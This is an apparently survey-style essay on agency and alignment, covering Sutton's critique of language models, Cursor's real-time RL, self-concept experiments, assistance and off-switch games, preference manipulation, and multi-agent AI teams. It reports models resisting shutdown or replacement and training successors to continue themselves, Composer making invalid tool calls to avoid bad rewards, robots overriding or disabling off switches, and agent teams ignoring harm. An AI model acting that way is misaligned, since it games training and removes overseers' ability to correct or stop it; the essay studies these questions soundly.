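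Sutton doesn't think language models are a good basis for an intelligent agent. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models learn what a person would say rather than what will happen, because they mimic people, who do have models of the world. He doesn't consider predicting the next token a real goal because it doesn't change anything in the world. Without a goal, he argued, there is no right or wrong thing to say, and so nothing to learn from. He also said that a model is never surprised, meaning that an unexpected reply doesn't change it.

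Patel answered that models do change course while reasoning, for example by abandoning a failing approach to a maths problem. Each side is right about a different candidate for the agent. If the search for "add_tax" finds nothing, the conversation will change direction, because the next tokens depend on the result. But the weights stay the same, so tomorrow's conversation may begin with the same bad guess.

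Kulveit and colleagues agree that something is missing, but they describe it as fast feedback from a model's actions. A language model learns in training, and its writing changes the world when people publish its text or carry out its plans, so it both learns and acts, as active inference expects of an agent. Kulveit told Daniel Filan, in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, that when he moves his hand, what he sees changes immediately. A model's words might take a year or more to reach the training data of a later model. Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to speed up this loop by training new models on published text from older ones (the slowest of the three methods), training on conversations with users, and updating a model continuously as people respond to it.

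Developers have since closed much of the gap. They commonly train coding models by having them work in simulated programming environments and rewarding good results, so these models do learn from the consequences of their actions. Cursor, which makes a code editor, also trains its Composer model on the reactions of real users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests the result and releases it, all in about five hours. In a comparative test with real users, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

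Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. The company had been discarding training examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail a task. Engineers fixed this. At some point in training, the model also learned to ask the user questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues describe the invalid calls as deliberate, but their account doesn't establish this, since training would strengthen a habit that avoided bad rewards whether or not the model planned it.

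If the agent includes the software and its actions are only the edits and searches that run, the broken calls don't count as actions. The example also shows control moving across the Cartesian cut, because the model learned from rewards when to edit and when to ask, decisions that engineers could have written into the software. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that more control will move into the model as developers train models on long sequences of tool use, and warns that this will leave people with fewer places to intervene.

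Sutton's claim that language models don't learn from acting is therefore no longer true in general. He could still reply that Composer doesn't learn during a conversation, whereas an animal learns as it acts. The system that learns is the weights together with Cursor's training process, which fits Kenton and colleagues' view that a trained policy usually isn't an agent without the process that trained it. Sutton's prediction that systems which learn entirely from experience will overtake those that start from human text remains untested. Composer only partly tests Kulveit and colleagues' theory, because they predicted that a faster loop would lead models to change the world to fit the models' own predictions, whereas Composer was pursuing rewards.

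### An overused word

Bent (2025) thinks, in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, that these arguments use the word "agent" too loosely. At one AI conference, one paper used the word for several language models set up to make medical decisions, and another used it for simulated players of hide and seek. Anthropic defines agents as systems in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools. The software company LangChain requires only that a language model decide an application's control flow.

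Bent proposes that an agent must, at minimum, make measurable and lasting changes to its environment, pursue goals in several steps, and keep a picture of the environment's state between interactions. Systems that meet these three requirements can still differ in degree, for example in how autonomous they are. A basic chatbot doesn't qualify, and neither does a model that handles each input separately. The bug-fixing system qualifies if its software saves notes for later sessions. The weights alone don't qualify because they keep no record of the shop's code.

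This would make research easier to compare, but Bent asks only whether a given system is an agent, so someone still has to decide what the system includes. Russell and Norvig's definition is broader than any of these, and it has remained useful because they offered it as a tool for analysis.

### What a model counts as itself

The choice of boundary can also affect a model's behaviour if the model has learned that boundary. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained versions of five open models, each on 1,200 short dialogues that taught one answer to what "I" refers to. The dialogues described what the model was and what would end it, but expressed no preferences. One version learned, for example, that it was its weights and would end when no copy of them existed.

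Hao and Ho then asked the models to approve or reject changes, such as replacing their weights and deleting every copy of the old ones. They also proposed shutting down each model and giving its work to either an identical or an unrelated replacement. The figures are averages over the five models.

| What "I" refers to | Rise in rejecting a change that ends it | Says an identical copy is itself | Accepts an identical replacement | Accepts an unrelated replacement |
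|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | n/a | under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 45 points | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Running process | 52 points | 0% | 11% | 5% |
| Family of models | 27 points | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 8 points | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | 24 points | 83% | 84% | 13% |

A model that identified with its weights usually accepted shutdown if the same weights would keep running elsewhere. One that identified with its running process rejected both replacements, because either would end that process. The training mostly changed what the models resisted, rather than making them more resistant to change in general.

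Another version learned to treat its tools as part of itself, which is close to defining the agent as the model and its software. It regarded an identical copy as itself 90% of the time. But when it had to choose what to carry over to a new system, it ranked its tools first only 4% of the time, down from 11% before training.

Models that identified with something a successor could share were also less likely to make the successor follow the human operator. When configuring a more capable successor, the untrained models made it follow the operator 96% of the time. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so only 41% to 46% of the time, and about as often they trained the successor as a continuation of themselves.

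These results are consistent across most of the models, but they come from a single training run for each version. One untrained model also refused to answer most questions about itself, which weakens the comparison. The models chose from lists in imaginary situations, with no access to tools or to their own weights. Hao and Ho note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published guidelines for their models don't settle what "I" refers to, so a model may pick up an answer that nobody chose.

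## Can alignment be described as an agent serving a human in its environment?

When a developer asks an AI system to fix a bug, the agent-environment framework treats the developer as part of the system's environment. The system's goal comes from a reward that someone chose earlier, and that reward may not match what the developer wants. In an assistance game, the system's goal is to give a person what they want, which it has to work out.

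*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot act in the same world. Both receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $s$ is the state of the world and $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the human's and the robot's actions. The parameter $\theta$ describes what the human wants, and only the human knows it. The robot starts with a probability for each possible $\theta$ and treats the human's actions as evidence about $\theta$.

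In inverse reinforcement learning, an older method, a robot watches someone and infers the reward they seem to be maximising. The robot should not adopt that reward as its own. If it sees a person make coffee every morning, it should want the person to have coffee, not want coffee for itself. The older method also assumes that people act as if no robot were there, but in an assistance game they have a reason to teach the robot.

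Suppose the two players make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth $1 - \theta$. The human goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one item or 50 of both. If $\theta$ is 0.49, a human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer only that $\theta$ was below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 but shows the robot that she values the two items about equally. The robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50 in total. Under the best pair of policies, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.446 and 0.554).

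Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a POMDP for a single agent, with $\theta$ as part of the hidden state. Assistance games therefore stay within the agent-environment framework, but add the assumption that one part of the environment, the human, knows the goal and acts on it.

### The off-switch game

This assumption can give a robot a reason to let people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is considering an action. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. Being off has a utility of 0, whether the robot or the human switches it off.

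Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth $+10$ to the human with probability 0.6 and $-10$ with probability 0.4. If the human always makes the right decision, the robot's options are worth

$$\text{act: } 0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2 \qquad\qquad \text{wait: } 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$$

Waiting is better because the human will stop the action if it is harmful. But if the human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, waiting is worth

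$$0.6 \times 10\,(1 - e) - 0.4 \times 10\,e = 6 - 10e$$

which is less than 2 when $e$ is above 0.4. More generally, a robot that thinks its action is good with probability $p$ (above one half) will wait only if $e < 1 - p$. In other words, it defers only to people who make fewer mistakes than it would. A robot that is 99% sure of itself will override anyone who errs more than 1% of the time.

Sometimes we don't want a robot to defer to the person it serves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They also model people who make most of their mistakes when little is at stake, which gives the robot more reason to defer on important decisions. But the incentive to defer disappears as the robot becomes more certain, and a very capable system may be certain about many things.

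Making the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants doesn't solve this, because the robot then chooses worse plans, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The result also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

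Some researchers argue that if we treat the human as an ordinary part of the environment, the robot loses its reason to wait for her decision before acting. For example, if the human allows half of all actions regardless of their value, an action worth 2 if taken immediately is worth only 1 if the robot waits. The argument is correct for a human who decides at random. But a POMDP can also contain a human whose decisions depend on the action's hidden value, and the robot should wait for that human even though she is part of the environment.

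A robot can also be hard to correct because it misreads what people do. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot taking turns to place four blocks. The person wants either an L, three blocks high with a fourth beside the bottom one, or a shape only two blocks high. After one turn each, two blocks stand in a column. The next block can go on top or at the side if the person wants the L, but it has to go at the side if she wants the lower shape.

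Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that someone who wants the L is equally likely to choose either position. If the robot initially assigns probability $b$ to the lower shape and sees the person place a block at the side, its new probability is $2b/(1+b)$. A robot that starts at 25% therefore reaches only 40%, so it puts the last block on top and completes an L. The robot also completes an L if the person puts her block on top, so when $b$ is below one third, she cannot get the lower shape with either move.

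Lazarski and Fernández Fisac fix this by having the robot expect people to choose their actions partly as signals. Someone who wanted the L would put the block on top to make this clear, so the robot infers from a block at the side that the person wants the lower shape. This simple calculation gives the best possible policies only in games where one move can reveal the goal. A person who wanted the L but carelessly put her block at the side would also now get the wrong shape.

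### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had only solved assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than $10^{400}$. In their game, a person builds a house in Minecraft on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and an assistant tries to help without seeing the plan. Both gain 1 point for each block correctly placed or removed, and lose 1 point for each one incorrectly placed or removed.

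A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Even after several adjustments, it contributed only about 7% of the house. In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the plan and the person's next action, and a separate search through possible futures uses these predictions to choose what to do. With the same simulated person, AssistanceZero contributed 27%.

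The assistant needs a simulated person to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues tried two that were close to perfectly rational, but these built houses much faster than real people, predicted real people's actions poorly and produced the worst assistants. The best simulated people combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded building sessions by five people.

The researchers then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants that resemble common AI products. One predicted what a person would do next, as a code-completion tool does, and the other was trained further to imitate an expert human helper. The figures for actions and share of the house built come from simulations. The ratings come from a study of 16 people. After a practice round, each person built a house alone and with each of three assistants, in random order.

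| Assistant | Actions the simulated person needed | Share of the house the assistant built | Helpfulness rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | n/a | n/a |
| Predicts the person | 240 | 2% | not in the study |
| Imitates an expert helper | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Expert human | n/a | n/a | 4.0 |

Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. It learned from corrections too, often removing the remaining misplaced blocks after someone removed one or two.

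This is good evidence that assistance games can work outside toy problems. But every training game came with a complete plan of the house, from which a computer could calculate the reward, and nobody has such a plan for what people want in general. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way, with one model playing a person who has a hidden task and another judging whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions, though it might also learn to fool the judge.

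The experiments didn't compare AssistanceZero with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. People would find it hard to judge in these comparisons whether a single step to the left was better than a step up. The results therefore don't show that assistance games would work better than RLHF, the method AI companies have relied on most.

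### Handing over to a policy that never changes

Critics of the agent model say it leads people to imagine an AI as an unchanging decision algorithm. Designers who assume this may expect to hand control to the system at a single moment, and think they have to solve every philosophical and technical problem before then. They may also overlook designs that people could keep revising.

But a fixed policy can still include learning, and developers keep changing the policy itself. Cursor, for example, retrains its coding model every few hours. The off switch matters because the handover would become a single moment only if a system could prevent later changes.

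Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, argues that a generally intelligent system wouldn't keep the policy its makers gave it. Even a robot waiter would need to act without supervision, invent its own subgoals and keep learning, and what it learned could gradually erase its original good behaviour. Minai concludes that perfect alignment is impossible in principle, and that we can hope at best for behaviour that is "almost always acceptable" to almost everyone. The argument shows that a useful agent would be able to disobey, but not that it would want to. Minai's definition of general intelligence also assumes part of the conclusion, because it requires an agent to exploit its environment on its own behalf.

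The fixed-policy criticism also concerns correction, because an AI that regarded its own algorithm as unchangeable might not understand an attempt to rewrite it. In an assistance game, the robot treats correction as evidence. When the human reaches for the off switch, the robot concludes that its plan was probably bad. But if the robot's starting beliefs give zero probability to the plan being bad, no evidence will change that, and engineers would have to rewrite those beliefs. The standard assistance game has no move that represents such a rewrite, but Orseau and Ring's model of an embedded agent can represent it because it lets the environment replace the agent's code.

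The critics also object that inverse reinforcement learning looks for one set of values behind everything a person does. It would have to explain a person's behaviour at ten and at twenty by the same values. Letting the values change arbitrarily at every step wouldn't help, because some sequence of values would then fit any behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' definition has this limitation because its $\theta$ is static.

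*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of the assistance game in which the human's wishes can change every round. It compares the total reward of the human and the assistant with that of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight. If both use suitable learning algorithms, they will eventually average at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of that reward. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of problem that most computer scientists believe to be different are the same. However, the assistant sees the reward after every round, which real assistants rarely do.

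The guarantee requires the whole sequence of wishes to be fixed before the game begins. Suppose there are ten possible wishes, the human has only nine signals, and the players score when the assistant guesses the wish. An adversary who chose each wish after studying the game so far could hold the players to an average success rate of 50%, even though some fixed pair of policies would have succeeded at least 90% of the time. This is a worst case, since people don't change their wishes to defeat an assistant. But the guarantee also doesn't cover wishes that change in response to what the assistant does, as people's wishes do.

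### When the system can change what people want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models a person's preferences as something the system's actions can change, so the same action can have different values before and after the preferences change. Its co-authors include Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell, who helped devise assistance games.

In the paper's main example, a recommendation system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would at first rate this at $-100$, but after the system has done it once, he believes the theories and rates each further one at $+100$. If the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, showing him conspiracy theories for ten steps earns it $-100 + 9 \times 100 = 800$ points. Influencing him increases its total whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

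Using only Bob's original preferences might not prevent this. If Bob already believed the theories when the system learned his preferences, it would work to keep him believing them, even if he later changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek most wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find a problem with each.

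| Preferences that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | It pays to make the person easier to please. |
| Those at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the person ends up approving of it. |
| Those at the start | The person may outgrow them, as Bob might. |
| Those the person would have had without the system | The system can't help them develop better ones. |
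| Those at each moment, with a ban on influence | The system may be able to do very little. |
| Those at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable. |
| One specially chosen set | Someone has to decide which set is right. |
| Every set the person could have, each of which must do at least as well as if the system did nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies. |

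An MDP can represent changes in a person's preferences by including those preferences in the state. But the designer still has to decide which preferences count, because the mathematics doesn't settle this. Suppose the system introduces Bob to exercise, which he hates at first and then loves. The numbers could be the same as if the system had manipulated him, but most people would think better of the system in this case. The framework can therefore describe how a system changes people, but it doesn't distinguish manipulation from education.

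*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that governing this influence is the main problem of alignment. It cites evidence that asking people about their preferences helps create those preferences. People view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the two numbers carry the same information. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it. An assistant may therefore change $\theta$ by asking a question to learn it.

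Kanwal and Tran want AI systems to influence people only in ways that those people endorse on reflection and that leave their values coherent, well informed and free from manipulation. These conditions are reasonable, but applying them requires the same judgements about good and bad influence that Carroll and colleagues couldn't derive from their formal models. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

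### Preferences or roles

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that satisfying preferences is the wrong aim for alignment. It criticises four assumptions: that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that aligning an AI with one person means satisfying that person's preferences, and that aligning it with many people means satisfying their combined preferences.

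Part of their case is that behaviour is a poor guide to values. The usual model of human error makes the probability of a choice $c$ proportional to $\exp(\beta\, \mathbf{E}[U(c)])$, where $U$ is utility and a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. If a person prefers tea to coffee by one unit of utility and $\beta = 2$, she chooses tea about 88% of the time. But real mistakes are systematic. For example, people misjudge small probabilities and fear losses more than they value gains. Inferring a person's biases along with their preferences doesn't fully solve the problem. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that even favouring simple explanations can't rule out absurd ones, such as that the tea drinker loves coffee and is trying to make herself unhappy.

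Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think preferences are secondary. People construct them from reasons and values, and sometimes have no common scale for comparing those values. They propose aligning each AI system with standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. For example, a client may want a tax assistant to hide some of his income. An assistant that only satisfied his preferences would do it, but one that met the standards of a good tax adviser would refuse.

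On this view, even RLHF has little to do with raters' own preferences. When raters compare two answers, they mostly judge which is better as an answer from an assistant. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that the collected judgements don't update as people and the world change.

A defender of assistance games could reply that $\theta$ can stand for anything a reward can express, including the standards of a profession. The mathematics would stay the same, but the person being served would no longer be the expert on $\theta$. In the off-switch game, the human's decision is good evidence because the goal is whatever benefits that human. The tax client is an unreliable source on what a good adviser should do, and he has an interest in getting it wrong. Someone also has to decide what each role requires, and people will disagree about that as they do about preferences.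 Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their proposal as a research agenda rather than a finished theory.

### Teaching reasons and character

Some current training methods resemble this proposal more than they resemble assistance games. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) reports experiments on older versions of the company's Claude models. Training a model to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour almost to zero on a test that put the model itself into fictional dilemmas. Training on the company's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well. Training a model on cases much like those in the test improved its score there, but it did no better in separate audits.

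These results suggest that a model can apply reasons it learned in one setting to a very different one. But Jack Lindsey, also of Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both can be true, because Kutasov and colleagues identified some kinds of training that carry over, while Lindsey was describing what often happens.

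This kind of training largely bypasses assistance games, since the model doesn't have to estimate a hidden $\theta$ or calculate the value of waiting. The agent-environment framework can describe the model before and after training as two different policies. But it doesn't explain why training a model to give advice should also change how it acts when it faces a dilemma itself. The explanation has to come from the model's internal workings, which the framework leaves out.

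Character training might also give a system a different reason to accept correction. The robot in the off-switch game stops deferring once it estimates that people make more mistakes than it does. A model that had learned to treat accepting shutdown as part of its role wouldn't need to make that comparison, so it might keep deferring even after it became more capable than its overseers. Lindsey's warning is a reason to doubt that it would keep deferring in situations very unlike its training.

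## Can intelligence and alignment be described without a single agent?

Assistance games and character training both try to make one AI system serve people well. Neither approach addresses the possibility that a process steers the world although no part of it is an agent, or that a group of well-behaved agents still does harm.

### Systems that optimise as a whole

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) drops the distinction between the optimiser and what it optimises. He defines an optimising system as a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite disturbances.

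One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess $x$ and repeatedly moves it a little way down the slope of $(x^2 - 2)^2$, which is lowest when $x^2 = 2$:

$$x \leftarrow x - 0.004\,x\,(x^2 - 2)$$

A first guess of 1 becomes 1.004 and gradually rises to 1.41421. If someone changes the guess to 5 while the program is running, the next step takes it to 4.54, and it eventually reaches the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result after such a change. The basin is smaller than Flint says, because it doesn't include every number the computer can store. The slope is zero at 0, so a guess of 0 never changes. A guess of $-1$ leads to $-\sqrt{2}$, and a guess of 23 jumps to about $-25$ and then moves further and further away. The program still fits the definition, because any guess above 0 and below about 15.8 leads to the right answer.

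Flint's other main example is a tree in a sealed block of soil and air, 100 metres on each side. The target is any arrangement in which the tree is fully grown, and the basin is every arrangement that contains a living tree or seed. Cutting off a branch changes the tree's final shape but doesn't stop it growing, and a tree cut down at the base can send up a new trunk. A robot that looks after a vase can cope with someone moving the vase, but a tiny change to the robot's memory may disable it. The tree can't be divided into an agent and its environment in this way. Its DNA isn't a separate agent, because every cell has a copy and DNA does nothing without the cell's machinery and the tree's supply of water and energy.

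A person trying to make money needs a working liver, but Flint's approach doesn't require deciding whether the liver is part of what does the optimising. He defines death as a disturbance pushing the whole system out of its basin, as when an anvil lands on an agent's head. One could also define an aligned assistant without mentioning its goals, as something that, when added to a person at work, leaves the target configurations unchanged and helps the system reach them sooner or more reliably.

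Flint deliberately leaves intention out of that definition, so an assistant that was only waiting for a chance to do something else would meet it until some disturbance gave it that chance. The definition also leaves out learning. A review beneath Flint's essay argues that an agent can steer many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in, an ability that Legg and Hutter's measure requires. A theory that left out this ability would put the risks from AI in the same class as pandemics and global warming, even though they need very different remedies from those two.

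Flint's account still requires someone to choose a boundary, such as the 100-metre block, and to decide how to compare the size of the target set with that of the basin. According to *Defining optimization*, researchers do not yet have an accepted formal definition of an optimising system.

### Services and a scientist that doesn't act

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that people could get the benefits of very capable AI from a large collection of services. A translation service takes in a text, returns a translation, and stops. It might know more history and chemistry than any person, but training it for quality and efficiency would focus that knowledge entirely on translating. Other services would develop new services, so AI could speed up AI research without any one system rewriting itself.

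The translator is still an agent by Russell and Norvig's definition, and Drexler expects some of the services to be agents with limited tasks. His proposal is therefore mostly about which agents to build. He wants their tasks to end, and he wants the process that develops a system to stay separate from the system it produces.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without trying to change it. One component would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. The system could assist human scientists or help them develop more powerful AI safely. It could also act as a guardrail by estimating the probability that an agent's command would cause harm before the agent ran it. The command would go ahead only if this probability was below a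 limit people had set.

Answers can also change the world. An election forecast might affect the result, and a forecaster could learn to favour self-fulfilling predictions. Bengio and colleagues would therefore keep the Scientist AI's training objective independent of what happens in the real world. They could also ask it for predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist. But such a prediction may be wrong about the real world, where people have read it.

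Someone could also easily build an agent out of this system. They could list a hundred things a company might do, ask the system how likely each is to double the company's profits, do the most promising one, and ask again. A short program could do the same without a person. So the design's safety depends partly on who can ask questions and what they do with the answers.

The usual reply to both proposals is that economic pressure favours agents. Customers will pay more for a system that finishes a job than for one that has to be prompted at each step, and a business owner might like a system that keeps finding ways to earn money. Drexler thought the incentives to build risky, self-transforming agents were "remarkably small", because services could do the same work more easily. Six years later, Bengio and colleagues observed that the leading companies were increasingly trying to build general-purpose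 agents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites a projection that the coding agent Claude Code would write over 20% of public changes to code on GitHub by the end of 2026.

This is good evidence of demand for systems that act over many steps. It is weaker evidence against Drexler's narrower claim, because a coding agent usually works on a task someone gave it and then stops. Cursor's frequent retraining makes the separation between development and use look less secure. Bengio and colleagues partly allow for the economic reply, since a guardrail is useful only if people build agents anyway.

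### Does the concept of an agent hold research back?

Gardner and Baulin think it does. They offer arguments and a count of ideas in the literature, and the arguments are stronger than the count.

They point out that researchers define "agent" in incompatible ways, some of which count thermostats and perhaps soap bubbles as agents. This mainly shows that papers should state which definition they use. They also hold that words like "belief" and "planning" add nothing to the mathematics of a neural network, which consists of operations on large arrays of numbers. That is right for someone who has the arrays and can calculate with them, but an observer without them may predict a system much better by assuming that it has a goal, as Orseau and colleagues found with their triangle and balloons.

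Their worry about accountability is more persuasive. People who regard a machine as an agent may trust it too much, and a human operator may take the blame for a failure they could hardly have prevented.

As an alternative, Gardner and Baulin recommend studying self-organisation, world models and materials that compute. Ant colonies and swarms of tiny robots show that a group can do what none of its members can, but Gardner and Baulin acknowledge that such groups still consist of agents. To show that the concept of an agent limits research, they would need to compare designs with and without agents on some task, and they don't. They also accept that self-organising systems could be harder to explain and control. Their own term "agential" shifts in meaning, which is the fault they complain of. It first means fully autonomous and self-producing, which only living things are, and later covers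 systems whose intelligence emerges from many interacting parts.

They turned their literature review into a network of 98 concepts and ranked them by PageRank, which scores a concept highly if other high-scoring concepts link to it. Criticism of human-centred ideas about AI ranked near the top, and they conclude that the agent paradigm is in "structural crisis", although agents based on language models were at the centre of the same network. They don't explain how they chose the papers, and anyone who reviews the literature in order to question a concept will collect a lot of criticism of it. Even a fair sample would show only that the criticism is popular, so the ranking adds very little to the arguments.

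### Teams of aligned agents

Experiments that keep the model the same and change how many copies work together give better evidence for looking beyond the single agent. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming tasks to one Claude agent and to a team of nine. The team's project manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another.

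One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which the instructions described as fatal if missed. Treating a patient cost \$4,000 and discharging one cost \$500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient to \$1,000 or less. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14, so the agents had to decide which goal to give up.

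Teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how safe the model is alone, or even from how a team did on another task.

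Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between single agents and teams on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, and when they noticed harm they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Across all models, single agents caught about 24 percentage points more of the cases than teams did. Adjusting for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it reduced the difference to about 4 points. The AI model that labelled these behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its labels. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

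The attempts to close the gap support the same explanation. Group chats and peer reviews didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable fix was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and put one coder in charge of the whole program's safety, with authority to change any file. Developers normally want an agent to stay within its assigned task, so the coders' behaviour wasn't obviously a fault in any of them.

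Those agents shared a goal, whereas Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that serve different people who share a scarce resource, and compared them with a single coordinator that serves everyone. The table gives results for two Claude models. The first two rows show the value of completed work as a share of the best possible. The last row shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the clinic also rebooked the patient who lost theirs.

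| What people share | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: one agent each | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| A queue for releasing software | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| A clinic's calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In a fourth setting, group orders and bookings, the coordinator met one person's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

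The reasons varied. With the computing budget, many agents never did anything. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. With group orders, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the special request, but in a third to a half of cases it ordered before receiving it. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages made 73% of Opus 5's failed attempts succeed, compared with 46% for just retrying. In the clinic, three extra instructions raised Opus 5's teams from 71% to 95%, well above the coordinator. Separate agents can therefore work well together, but each setting needed a different fix.

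### Losing influence with nobody at fault

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extends this worry to whole societies. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI systems can fill most of these roles, that need will shrink, and so will people's power to object by striking, leaving or refusing to cooperate. Losing influence in one area can also weaken it in another, for example when companies that no longer depend on workers use their wealth to influence laws. All of this can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone or seeking power.

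No experiment comparable to the team studies supports this argument about incentives. People might keep their influence by owning AI systems and voting on how to use them, and good AI advice might help them notice early if they were losing it. But aligning each system with its owner wouldn't be enough to prevent that loss, because the owners' own interests could drive it.

### What game theory can add

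A defender of the agent-environment framework can reply that it was never limited to one agent. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games, in which the next state depends on everyone's actions:

$$P(s' \mid s, a^1, \dots, a^n)$$

Each agent $i$ has its own reward $R^i$ and, in later versions, its own percepts. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, each agent faces an ordinary environment. The policies form a Nash equilibrium if no agent can get more reward by changing its own policy alone. (Embedded agents, such as the cooperating twins, need a different notion of equilibrium.)

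This theory explains part of what Paliskara and colleagues found. A coordinator that receives every percept and controls every action can copy whatever a team does, so the best possible coordinator is at least as good as the best possible team. The clinic teams overtook their coordinator only because that coordinator was far from the best possible one.

Game theory can also reproduce diffusion of responsibility. Suppose that $n$ coders all want a program to be safe, that this is worth $b$ to each, and that checking it costs whoever does so $c$. In one equilibrium, everyone checks with the same probability, and the chance that nobody does is

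$$\left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{n/(n-1)}$$

If the burden of checking is a tenth of the benefit of safety, a coder working alone always checks. The chance that nobody checks is 1% with two coders and about 7% with eight. Appointing a safety lead corresponds to a different equilibrium of the same game, in which one coder always checks and the others rely on it. However, Srinivasan and colleagues' agents seem to have skipped checks because checking was outside their assigned tasks, and nothing suggests that they were weighing the burden against the benefit.

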